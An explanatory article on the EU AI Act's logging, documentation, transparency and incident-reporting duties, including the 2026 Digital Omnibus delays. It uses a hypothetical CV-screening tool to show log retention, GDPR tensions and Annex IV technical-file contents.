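# Transparency, logging and documentation duties under the EU AI Act

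## What does the EU AI Act regulate, and when do its duties start?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since February 2025. It bans a short list of practices, sets conditions for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and places separate duties on companies that make large AI models. Companies must log what a system does, document how they built it, inform the people it affects and report serious harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the first amendments to the Act in July 2026 and delayed the main rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months.

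### A law about products

The AI Act is product legislation. Manufacturers of toys or medical devices must meet set requirements before selling in the EU and keep documents showing that they have done so, and the Act extends this scheme to AI. RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, notes that the legislators followed EU product law in many respects, and that terms such as "placing on the market" already existed there.

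Duties are therefore tied to particular moments in a product's commercial life. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines two of them. Placing an AI system or model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either directly to the organisation that will run it or for the supplier's own use. The Act also regulates use itself but does not define the word. It does not cover most research and testing before release, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions.

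A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A company that does this is still the provider if it hired a contractor to write the code. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. Importers and distributors also have duties, mostly to check that the provider has met its own.

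The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Article 2*, the clause on scope. It also applies to deployers in the EU, and to providers and deployers elsewhere if someone in the EU uses their system's output.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk by two routes. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. If one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product, an AI system is high-risk if it is that product or a safety component of it. The Omnibus narrowed this route. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component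 unless its failure would endanger health or safety, and AI in machinery now comes under the separate machinery regulation.

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named within each area count as high-risk, and Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do no more than a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Most AI systems are in neither annex. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act cites an estimate, from when the Act was proposed, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

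The Act treats models separately from systems, because a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Under Article 3, a general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many different systems. A company cannot easily tell from that wording whether its model qualifies, so the Commission added an indicative test in guidelines of July 2025. A model meets the test if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that figure can still fall outside the definition if it does only one narrow task.

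Article 51 of the Act sets another threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced models, and classes it as a model with systemic risk. Systemic risk here means the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that can spread through the many products built on one model. The provider may dispute the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

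### A CV-screening tool as an example

The following sections use the same example. A company in the United Kingdom builds a tool that scores job applications and ranks the applicants. It builds the tool on another firm's general-purpose language model and sells the tool under its own name to an employer in Germany.

The UK company is the provider of the AI system, and it is also a downstream provider because it integrates a model. The German employer is the deployer. The firm that made the language model is the model provider and has its own duties, even if it doesn't know the screening tool exists. Job applicants have no duties, but several of the other parties' duties exist to benefit them.

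The tool is high-risk because point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (quoted from the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as an example. The exemption for minor tasks is unlikely to apply. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human review of the tool's output does not by itself change its classification under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

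The employer would become the provider under Article 25 if it put its own name on the tool or substantially modified it. The UK company would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The UK company itself depends on the model provider for facts that it could not discover alone. Article 25(4) requires the UK company and the model provider to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the model provider will give. A model provider cannot avoid this agreement by releasing its model under an open-source licence. The Omnibus made breaches of these cooperation duties subject to fines.

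### Who owes what to whom

The four kinds of duty are logging, documentation, informing people and incident reporting. The system logs events automatically while it runs. People write documentation, mostly before sale, to describe how they built, tested and controlled the system. Informing people means telling a deployer, a worker, an applicant or the public something they would otherwise not know. Incident reporting begins only once something has gone wrong. Meeting one duty does not satisfy another. For example, the technical file can show whether the UK company tested the screening tool for bias, but a log is needed to show how the tool ranked a particular applicant.

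| Who owes the duty | Logging | Documentation | Informing people | Reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Builds in automatic logging; keeps the logs it controls, for the market surveillance authority | Technical documentation, for the authority and any outside assessor | Instructions for use, to the deployer | To the market surveillance authority |
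| Deployer of a high-risk system | Keeps the logs it controls, for the authority | In some cases a fundamental rights impact assessment, with notice to the authority | Notice to workers and to people subject to decisions | To the provider first, then to the importer or distributor and the authority |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | No duty | Technical documentation, for the AI Office; information for downstream providers | Summary of training content, to the public | No duty |
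| Provider of a model with systemic risk (in addition) | No duty | Evaluation results and adversarial tests, for the AI Office | No further duty | To the AI Office |
| Provider of a chatbot or content generator | No duty | No duty | Notice to users that they are dealing with AI; machine-readable marks on synthetic content | No duty |
| Deployer that publishes deepfakes | No duty | No duty | Disclosure to the audience that the content is artificial | No duty |

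In the example, a national market surveillance authority supervises the UK company. If the model's maker had also built the screening tool, only the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would supervise the tool.

The maximum fines depend on the breach. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* has the amended text for AI systems:

- for prohibited practices, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover;
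- for breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers, €15 million or 3%;
- for giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, €7.5 million or 1%.

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, or the lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extended this relief to slightly larger firms, the "small mid-caps", except in fines for prohibited practices. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine model providers up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher.

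The 3% tier covers a closed list of articles that does not include Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents. For most systems, the penalty for a missed report therefore depends on national rules. Where the AI Office is the supervisor, however, the tier covers a breach of any applicable provision.

### The timetable

These dates come from the Act as amended by the Omnibus, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date for every milestone it lists.

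- **2 February 2025:** definitions and the original prohibitions.
- **2 August 2025:** duties of providers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's power to enforce those model duties; duties under Article 50 to tell people about chatbots and synthetic content.
- **2 December 2026:** new prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content, for generators already on the market before August 2026.
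- **2 August 2027:** model duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.
- **2 December 2027:** duties for high-risk systems under Annex III.
- **2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk systems under Annex I.

Model providers thus had a year in which the duties applied to them but the Commission could not fine them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the European Commission says it held "technical compliance dialogues" with the makers of the most advanced models during that year and intends to continue to try such talks first.

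The screening tool's duties start on 2 December 2027. However, under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. This depends on when the first unit of the design was sold, so if the UK company lawfully sells one copy in November 2027, it may keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

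The duty to report serious incidents, set out in Article 73, probably won't apply to anyone before December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, but the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. In recital 40, the legislators explain that technical standards and official guidance were late, and that the national supervisory authorities were too. Companies would have had to comply without knowing how, at a cost the legislators thought unjustified.

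Most of the delay arose with public bodies and standard-setters, and the companies due to comply received the extra time. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. Almost a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) named only five that had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, with three more awaiting a final national decision. The Commission had planned to issue its guidelines on which systems are high-risk in February 2026, but did not publish a draft until May.

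The Commission had first proposed that the rules start a set period after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 16 months after the original date for Annex III and 12 months after the original date for Annex I. Parliament and the Council turned those limits into fixed dates. Companies can now plan around known dates, but the rules will start then even if the standards are ready earlier or are still missing.

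In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported simpler administration but were concerned about postponing the core high-risk rules while the technology was changing quickly. They asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions had already condemned the wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of fundamental rights.

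The legislators say in recital 2 that the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That is largely fair when applied to the content of the duties, and the Future of Privacy Forum also found the core obligations unchanged. It is hard to accept when applied to timing, because the postponement also moved the cut-off in Article 111(2). Under the old timetable, a screening tool first sold in 2027 would have needed logs and a technical file from its first day on sale. Now it needs neither until its provider significantly changes the design, which may be years after December 2027.

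## What must a high-risk AI system log, and how long are the logs kept?

Three articles of the AI Act govern logs. Article 12 sets out what a high-risk system must be able to record about its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The Omnibus postponed these duties but did not change their wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation, lists amendments to Articles 11, 17, 25 and 27 in this part of the Act, but none to Articles 12, 19 or 26.

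### Article 12, clause by clause

Article 12(1), in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The provider must design the system to record events itself, so notes that a recruiter types up afterwards do not count. The paragraph does not require anyone to switch logging on. An employer that switched it off would more likely breach Article 26(1), which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use.

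The second paragraph narrows down which events matter. Logging must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- (a) identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification (a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose);
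- (b) supporting post-market monitoring, the collection and review of performance data after sale that Article 72 requires of providers;
- (c) helping the deployer to monitor the system in use, as Article 26(5) requires.

For the CV-screening tool, purpose (a) would cover a sudden fall in the scores of applicants with foreign degrees, or a switch to a different language model. Purpose (b) would cover a slow change in average scores over a year, and purpose (c) would cover an afternoon when the tool failed to read half the CVs. Explaining a result to the person it affected is not among the three purposes, though a log kept for purpose (a) will often help with this.

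The third paragraph contains the article's only fixed list, and it applies only to remote biometric identification. Such systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. Their logs must record at least:

- the start and end, by date and time, of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
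- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item refers to Article 14(5), which bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this double check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The minimum list does not include the input from searches that found nothing. This protects passers-by, because the system need not store their faces. It also prevents investigators from using the minimum log to find people the system should have recognised but missed.

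### What the article leaves open

For every other high-risk system, Article 12 lists no fields, sets no file format and has no rule on protecting logs against later alteration. The aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, concludes that providers must use their risk assessment and the system's purpose to work out what to record. Under its procedure, the provider first defines the system's purpose and any planned changes, then lists situations that could create a risk or amount to a substantial modification. Developers check whether existing logs would reveal each situation. If not, the provider defines a new event to log and weighs the cost of recording it against the benefit.

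Two makers of competing screening tools could both follow this procedure in good faith and still produce logs that can't be compared. One might record only the score, while the other might also record the version of the language model and any warnings the tool gave. Article 12 calls for an "appropriate" level of traceability but provides no measure for deciding whether the first log is enough.

BSI's *AI system logging*, a proposal for a European standard written while the Act was still a draft, envisaged a common format, with machine-readable schemas that would fix both the structure and the meaning of log entries. It predicted that more automated checking would reduce costs for small companies and assessors. According to the proposal, Commission observers said that real-time transmission might be unnecessary, and that a "blackbox" from which someone retrieves data when needed might be enough.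 The later international draft includes a data model only as an optional annex.

### Who keeps the logs

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, reprints both provisions in its guide to record-keeping.

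Who controls the logs depends on how the tool runs. If the UK company hosts it and the employer's recruiters use it through a browser, the company controls most of the logs. If the employer runs the tool on its own servers, the employer does. Often the company has the scores and the employer's recruitment software has a record of what the recruiters did with them. Each then applies the retention test to the logs it controls, and neither article requires them to choose the same period.

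The firm that supplies the language model may also keep logs of every request the tool sends. Articles 19 and 26(6) do not apply to that firm because it is neither the tool's provider nor its deployer. If the UK company needs those logs, it has to secure access to them in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

Financial institutions that are subject to internal governance requirements under EU financial services law must keep their AI logs as part of the documentation they hold under that law, whether they are providers or deployers. This means they don't need a separate archive, but the rule sets no retention period, which leaves some doubt about whether the six-month minimum also applies. The rule doesn't cover their suppliers, so a software company that sold a credit-scoring tool to a bank would keep its own logs under the ordinary rule.

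The Omnibus added Article 2(13), which allows the logging duties to be reduced for AI in products covered by Annex I. It permits limits on the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the law on a product, such as a medical device, already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The limits can apply to Articles 12 and 19 but not to Article 26, so a hospital could still have to keep a device's logs even if the device's maker no longer had to meet Article 12 in full.

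### What the draft standards add

Much of the missing detail should come from harmonised standards, which give companies that follow them a presumption of compliance. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including logging, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The logging standard must cover every element of Article 12, but the request does not extend to Article 19 or Article 26. A provider could therefore follow the finished standard and still have no presumption that it had kept its logs long enough.

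*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation for logging. The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and maps its own clauses to the Act.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main criterion. An organisation must consider risk when it decides which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events to log. The draft groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

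- operation, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes;
- automated monitoring, including signs of unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, and model drift (a growing mismatch between a model and the data it meets in use);
- human oversight, such as a person stepping in to correct the system.

A log entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the content itself and a severity rating. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists error codes, retries, fallback steps and escalation as information to log, along with user IDs "where privacy permits". These details help diagnose a breakdown. But when a screening tool ranks someone unfairly, the log records the result as an ordinary outcome, and only a bias check or an attentive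 recruiter would mark it as a problem.

Several provisions of the draft are weaker than they first appear. It recommends timestamps but does not require them. An organisation must identify its own requirements for protecting the log's integrity, and logging "can include" checks for tampering but need not. The documentation rules are stricter. The provider must explain and justify its criteria for choosing events, the accuracy of its timestamps and any limits on storage, and must specify what the system does when the log's memory is full. An inspector can therefore examine the provider's reasons even where the standard does not require a particular result. The draft also acknowledges that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running".

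The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, dates from May 2026. An earlier title also mentioned transparency and human oversight, but the draft now covers only logging. It has provisions on continually reassessing which events to log, and the contents list from the German standards body DIN (2026) includes a table summarising those events. An event can also be something expected that does not happen, such as a missed nightly bias check.

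CEN's draft also defines "traceability", which the Act does not. The automatic logs must allow someone to reconstruct how the system was functioning. From that reconstruction, an authority or the provider must be able to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this requirement without showing why the system ranked one applicant below another.

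Under the same draft, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs are kept at least until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm here includes interference with fundamental rights, even if it is economic or the person affected does not know about it.

Smith reported in June 2026 that neither standard was finished, though ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. A 12-week enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and comment on the European draft, opened on 28 May 2026, according to the entry for ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), the planned Serbian version. The catalogue entry for the draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before Article 12 starts to apply to the screening tool. The standard will have no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. The quality-management standard,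 EN 18286, was cited there on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

To save time, the standards bodies can skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, under a decision described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they do this with the logging standard, companies will get it sooner, but it will still contain any faults that commenters found.

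### Spain's guide to records

Until the standards arrive, companies can use guidance from national regulators. AESIA's guide, for example, came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI systems under supervision. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it once the Omnibus became law. It lists 19 kinds of information that records often contain, including a unique identifier, the time of each action, the model's version and settings, the source of the input data, and the output.

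One of its worked examples, a system that evaluates employees for promotion, is close to CV screening. The suggested record covers:

- the date and time of each action, and the user who performed it;
- the candidate's profile, including education, experience and skills;
- the scores, comments and notes from each assessment;
- the decision that followed and the justification for it;
- alerts about discriminatory patterns, such as frequent promotion of one gender.

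The example goes further than Article 12, which covers only automatic records, because it includes a justification that someone has to write. But it omits the model version, which is in the guide's general list. Without the version, an investigator could not tell whether a disputed score came from the system as originally sold or from a later update.

AESIA also suggests putting a professional who neither develops nor administers the system in charge of capturing the records. Under its advice, someone must authorise and document every deletion, and nobody may destroy records involved in legal proceedings without permission.

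### A sample log entry for the CV-screening tool

The example entry below mainly uses fields from AESIA's guide and the ISO/IEC draft, and no rule prescribes it. Suppose that the UK company first sells the tool in January 2028, so Article 12 applies, and that the tool scores an application to the German employer on 1 March. The letters refer to the three purposes in Article 12(2).

| Field | Example | Purpose |
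|---|---|---|
| Entry number and link | 482-17, followed by 482-18 | (a), (b), (c): connects the entries about one application |
| Time | 2028-03-01, 09:14:07, UTC+1 | (a), (b), (c): puts events in order |
| Event type | Application scored | (c): lets the employer count and filter events |
| Tool version and settings | Version 4.2.1; shortlist cut-off at 60 points | (a): reveals a possible substantial modification |
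| Language model version | Release of 12 January 2028 | (a): reveals a change by the model's maker |
| Vacancy and criteria | Vacancy 931; criteria set 3 | (c): shows whether the employer used the tool as intended |
| Applicant | Code A-7714 | (a): lets an investigator find the entry after a complaint |
| Input | Reference to the stored CV, with its digital fingerprint | (a): identifies the file behind the result |
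| Output | 41 points out of 100; rank 212 of 260 | (b): lets the provider follow scores over time |
| Warning | Two-column layout; about 30% of text not read | (a), (c): signals an unreliable result |
| Human action, in the linked entry | 11:32:50; recruiter R-08 confirmed the rejection | (c): shows whether recruiters ever depart from the ranking |

The digital fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches it. The tool can therefore log the fingerprint to record which CV it read, without copying the CV into the log.

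The warning may be the most useful field for the applicant, because it shows an investigator that the tool missed almost a third of the CV. Without it, the score of 41 points looks like an assessment of the applicant's merits. Neither Article 12 nor AESIA's promotion example mentions unread text, so the field will exist only if someone at the UK company thought of unusual layouts when assessing the risks.

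The entry contains nothing about ethnicity, religion or health. Discrimination falls under purpose (a), but a single entry can rarely reveal it, because an investigator has to compare results across groups. Article 4a, which the Omnibus inserted, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data of this kind when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A separate, protected data set would meet those conditions more easily than the daily log.

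### A complaint after seven months

The employer rejects the applicant on 1 March 2028. The applicant later hears that other people with two-column CVs also failed, and complains on 1 October. An employer that deletes logs after exactly six months will have erased the entry on 1 September, including the warning about unread text, the version numbers and the score.

Whether the employer has broken the law depends on the phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose". In the employer's favour, the Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies for the system, here ranking applicants, and that use ends when the employer fills the vacancy. The purposes in Article 12(2) concern monitoring, and a diligent employer can review a recruitment round within weeks. The legislators also did not tie the retention period to the time limits for legal claims.

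The case for keeping hiring logs longer than six months is stronger. Articles 19 and 26(6) require a retention period that is both appropriate and at least six months long. If six months were always enough, the first condition would add nothing. Harm in hiring also takes time to appear, because applicants do not see one another's scores and a biased pattern may emerge only after several rounds. AESIA likewise advises keeping records meant to guarantee a non-discriminatory process for as long as that aim requires, since someone may need to analyse past decisions.

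The retention rule in CEN's draft could support the applicant too, if losing a job opportunity counts as irreversible harm, which is open to argument. The employer can pay compensation but can hardly give the applicant a post that someone else now holds. The draft is not binding, and even a harmonised version would carry no presumption of compliance with Article 26(6).

The articles also do not specify when the six months begin. The natural reading is that they run from the creation of the entry, so they would end on 1 September. An employer that counted from when the vacancy closed, say on 15 May, would keep the entry until 15 November and could still answer the complaint. The UK company may also hold its own copy with a later deletion date. If the applicant had started legal proceedings in August, the employer would have had to suspend deletion under AESIA's advice. As it is, the applicant's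 access to the evidence depends on settings that the employer and the UK company chose for their own reasons.

### Logging and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prevents organisations from simply logging everything and keeping it for years. Its principle of data minimisation allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its principle of storage limitation allows the organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The sample entry is personal data even though it contains a code in place of a name, because the employer can match the code to the name.

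The AI Act does not override these principles. Article 2(7), as reworded by the Omnibus, confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, with specific provision only for bias detection and regulatory sandboxes. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, attributes the tension between the two laws to the fact that the AI Act regulates product safety, while the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right.

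For the first six months, the conflict with the GDPR is small because the duty to keep the logs gives the employer a legal reason to keep them. After that, the employer has only its own estimate of what period is "appropriate", which it may have to defend before a data protection authority. Deleting the logs at six months carries almost no risk under the GDPR and an uncertain risk under the AI Act, so a cautious company will probably delete them then.

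The exception for data protection law in Articles 19 and 26(6) does not settle how long logs must be kept. When another law also applies, the aai-institute's guide advises keeping logs for the longer of the two periods. That works if the other law sets a minimum, as a bookkeeping rule might. But the GDPR's storage principle acts as an upper limit, so always choosing the longer period could breach it.

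In their opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS, the two EU data protection bodies, said that the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that the final version could be out by the end of the year.

In the meantime, the most effective step is to record less. On a literal reading, Article 19 covers every log that a high-risk system generates automatically, including entries that Article 12(2) does not require. A company that records everything may therefore have to keep everything for six months. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, sets out a sequence for scraping that would also suit logs. The organisation defines precisely what it will collect, filters out what it does not need, and then pseudonymises or anonymises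 the rest where feasible.

Pseudonymising means replacing names with codes and storing the key elsewhere, so the employer can still find applicant A-7714 when a complaint arrives. Full de-identification, which the ISO/IEC draft also covers, removes every link to a person. This resolves the privacy problem, but the employer could not tell which of the 260 entries belonged to the applicant who complained.

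Storing a reference to the CV has a similar drawback. Once the employer deletes the CV, the reference points to a file that no longer exists. An applicant who kept the original file can still use the fingerprint to show that the tool read that file.

Deletion in stages would keep more of the evidence. VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft describes a similar approach, in which only logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes go into long-term storage. The employer could delete the CV and the recruiter's identity after six months, and keep the applicant's code, the version numbers, the score and the warning until the deadline for legal claims had passed. On 1 October it could then still show that the tool had read only about 70% of the CV. It would also need to keep the key that links the code to the applicant, and under the GDPR it would have to justify keeping that key as well.

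## What must the technical file of a high-risk system show, and who checks it?

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as the UK company's screening tool, to draw up technical documentation, often called the technical file, before sale and to keep it up to date. Under the amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file must show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. It must also give the authorities and notified bodies enough clear information to judge this for themselves. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The UK company will probably never deal with one, because the Act lets it check its own file, but an authority may ask to see the file later.

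### The nine points of Annex IV

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the file, "as applicable to the relevant AI system". The right-hand column below gives examples of what the UK company might write about version 4.2.1 of its tool.

| Point | Required content | Example for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, provider, version, hardware, connected software, user interface, instructions for use | Ranks applications for office jobs in German and English; runs in a browser; exchanges data with the employer's recruitment software |
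| 2. Development | Methods, outside components, design choices, architecture, data, oversight measures, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | Which language model the tool uses and with what prompts; where the test CVs came from; signed test reports |
| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, input specifications | Accuracy for applicants with foreign degrees; text lost from two-column CVs |
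| 4. Performance metrics | Why the chosen measures suit the system | Why agreement with experienced recruiters is a good test, given that recruiters may be biased |
| 5. Risk management | The system required by Article 9 | Risks such as unfair rejection, the measures against them and the risk that remains |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's lifetime | Each update, including new releases of the language model |
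| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed description of other solutions | The quality-management standard; the company's own solutions elsewhere |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy | The signed declaration |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the provider evaluates performance, including its monitoring plan | Which figures the employer sends back, and what change in them triggers a review |

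Point 2 is the longest. The company must explain what it designed the tool to optimise for, how relevant the different parameters are and what trade-offs it made. If the tool favours applicants who resemble people the employer hired before, the file must describe that choice and the reasons for it. The test reports must cover potentially discriminatory effects. The people responsible must date and sign each report, so an investigator can find out who was responsible for a test and what the company knew at the time.

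Point 2 also covers changes that the company plans in advance. These do not count as substantial modifications, so the company does not have to repeat the conformity assessment. This gives the company a reason to list every update it can think of, including new releases of the language model. But the file must also describe how the tool will perform after each planned change, and the company can hardly do that for a language model that does not exist yet.

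Annex IV sets no minimum performance levels. If the company reported that the tool ranks applicants with foreign degrees less accurately than others, that would satisfy point 3. The authority would still have to decide whether the tool reaches the "appropriate level of accuracy" that Article 15 requires, using metrics that the company chose and defended under point 4.

### When someone else built the language model

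In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) applied these requirements to a recruitment system much like the example. The team included academics and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their system uses another company's language model, without further training, to extract information from CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and wrote 488 questions that a provider should be able to answer.

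One question is which features of an applicant the provider assumes will predict job performance. As evidence, the researchers suggest keeping the prompts and running ablation tests, in which developers remove one item from a CV, such as the name of a university, and measure how the score changes. Another is which events in third-party systems could cause errors. For this question, they suggest version control, a fallback procedure and monitoring for unusual outputs.

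A provider can run an ablation test on any model it can query, even if the model's maker keeps the design secret. Other parts of the file depend on what the maker discloses. Annex IV requires a description of the computing resources used for training and, where relevant, of the training data and its origin. The UK company has neither kind of information about the language model. Under the Act, the maker must prepare a detailed description for the authorities but must give downstream providers only a shorter one, which Punzi and colleagues call a strict subset of the first. The company is therefore entitled to less information about the tool's main component than the authorities are, although it is responsible for the tool's conformity.

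The written agreement required by Article 25(4) should close this gap. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any. They point out that large model makers have far more bargaining power than the companies that build on their models. The UK company may have to accept the maker's standard terms, although both sides now risk a fine if they neglect the agreement.

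For a pre-trained model from another firm, point 2(a) of Annex IV requires only an account of how the company used, integrated or modified it. If the provider developed the system without training a model, Article 10, on data quality, applies only to the test data, and the researchers wrote their data questions on that basis. On this reading, the company must test whether the tool discriminates, but its file need not examine whether the language model learned from biased text. A stricter reading is possible, because Article 10(1) covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models", and the language model was trained, even if not by the company.

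The checklist has no official status, and its creators have not yet evaluated it with users in real companies. One question still refers to Article 10(5), which the Omnibus deleted when it moved the rules on sensitive data to Article 4a. Even so, the 488 questions give a fair idea of how much work the nine points require.

### Keeping the file and monitoring the tool

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file for ten years after placing the system on the market, together with the declaration of conformity, the quality-management documents and any decisions by a notified body. The Omnibus did not change this rule. Because the UK company is outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the file for the same period. If the company sells the tool for several years, it is unclear whether the ten years run from the first sale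 or the last.

The file will therefore outlast most logs. When the applicant complained after seven months, the employer might already have deleted the log entry, but the authority could still learn from the file whether the company knew about the problem with two-column CVs.

A quality management system is a company's written policies and procedures for making and maintaining its products. Article 17 lists 13 subjects it must cover, including design control, testing, data management and incident reporting. The last of the 13 is an accountability framework, which allocates responsibility among managers and other staff. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Act does not otherwise prescribe a company's internal governance.

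Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system after sale throughout its lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical file. The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026. Under the Omnibus, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. The legislators wanted to let providers adapt the plan to their own organisation, but this freedom will make it harder for authorities to compare plans.

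The company cannot directly measure how many good applicants the screening tool turned away, whatever template the plan follows, because nobody can observe how well rejected applicants would have done. The employer can report how the people it hired performed, and the company can monitor whether the tool treats groups differently and whether recruiters overrule it.

### Relief for smaller companies

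The original Act let small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 staff, provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both groups must also stay within financial limits. Companies that use the option must still cover all nine points. They must do so on a form that the Commission is required to create and notified bodies must accept. The amended article sets no deadline for the form, and companies cannot rely on the option until it exists.

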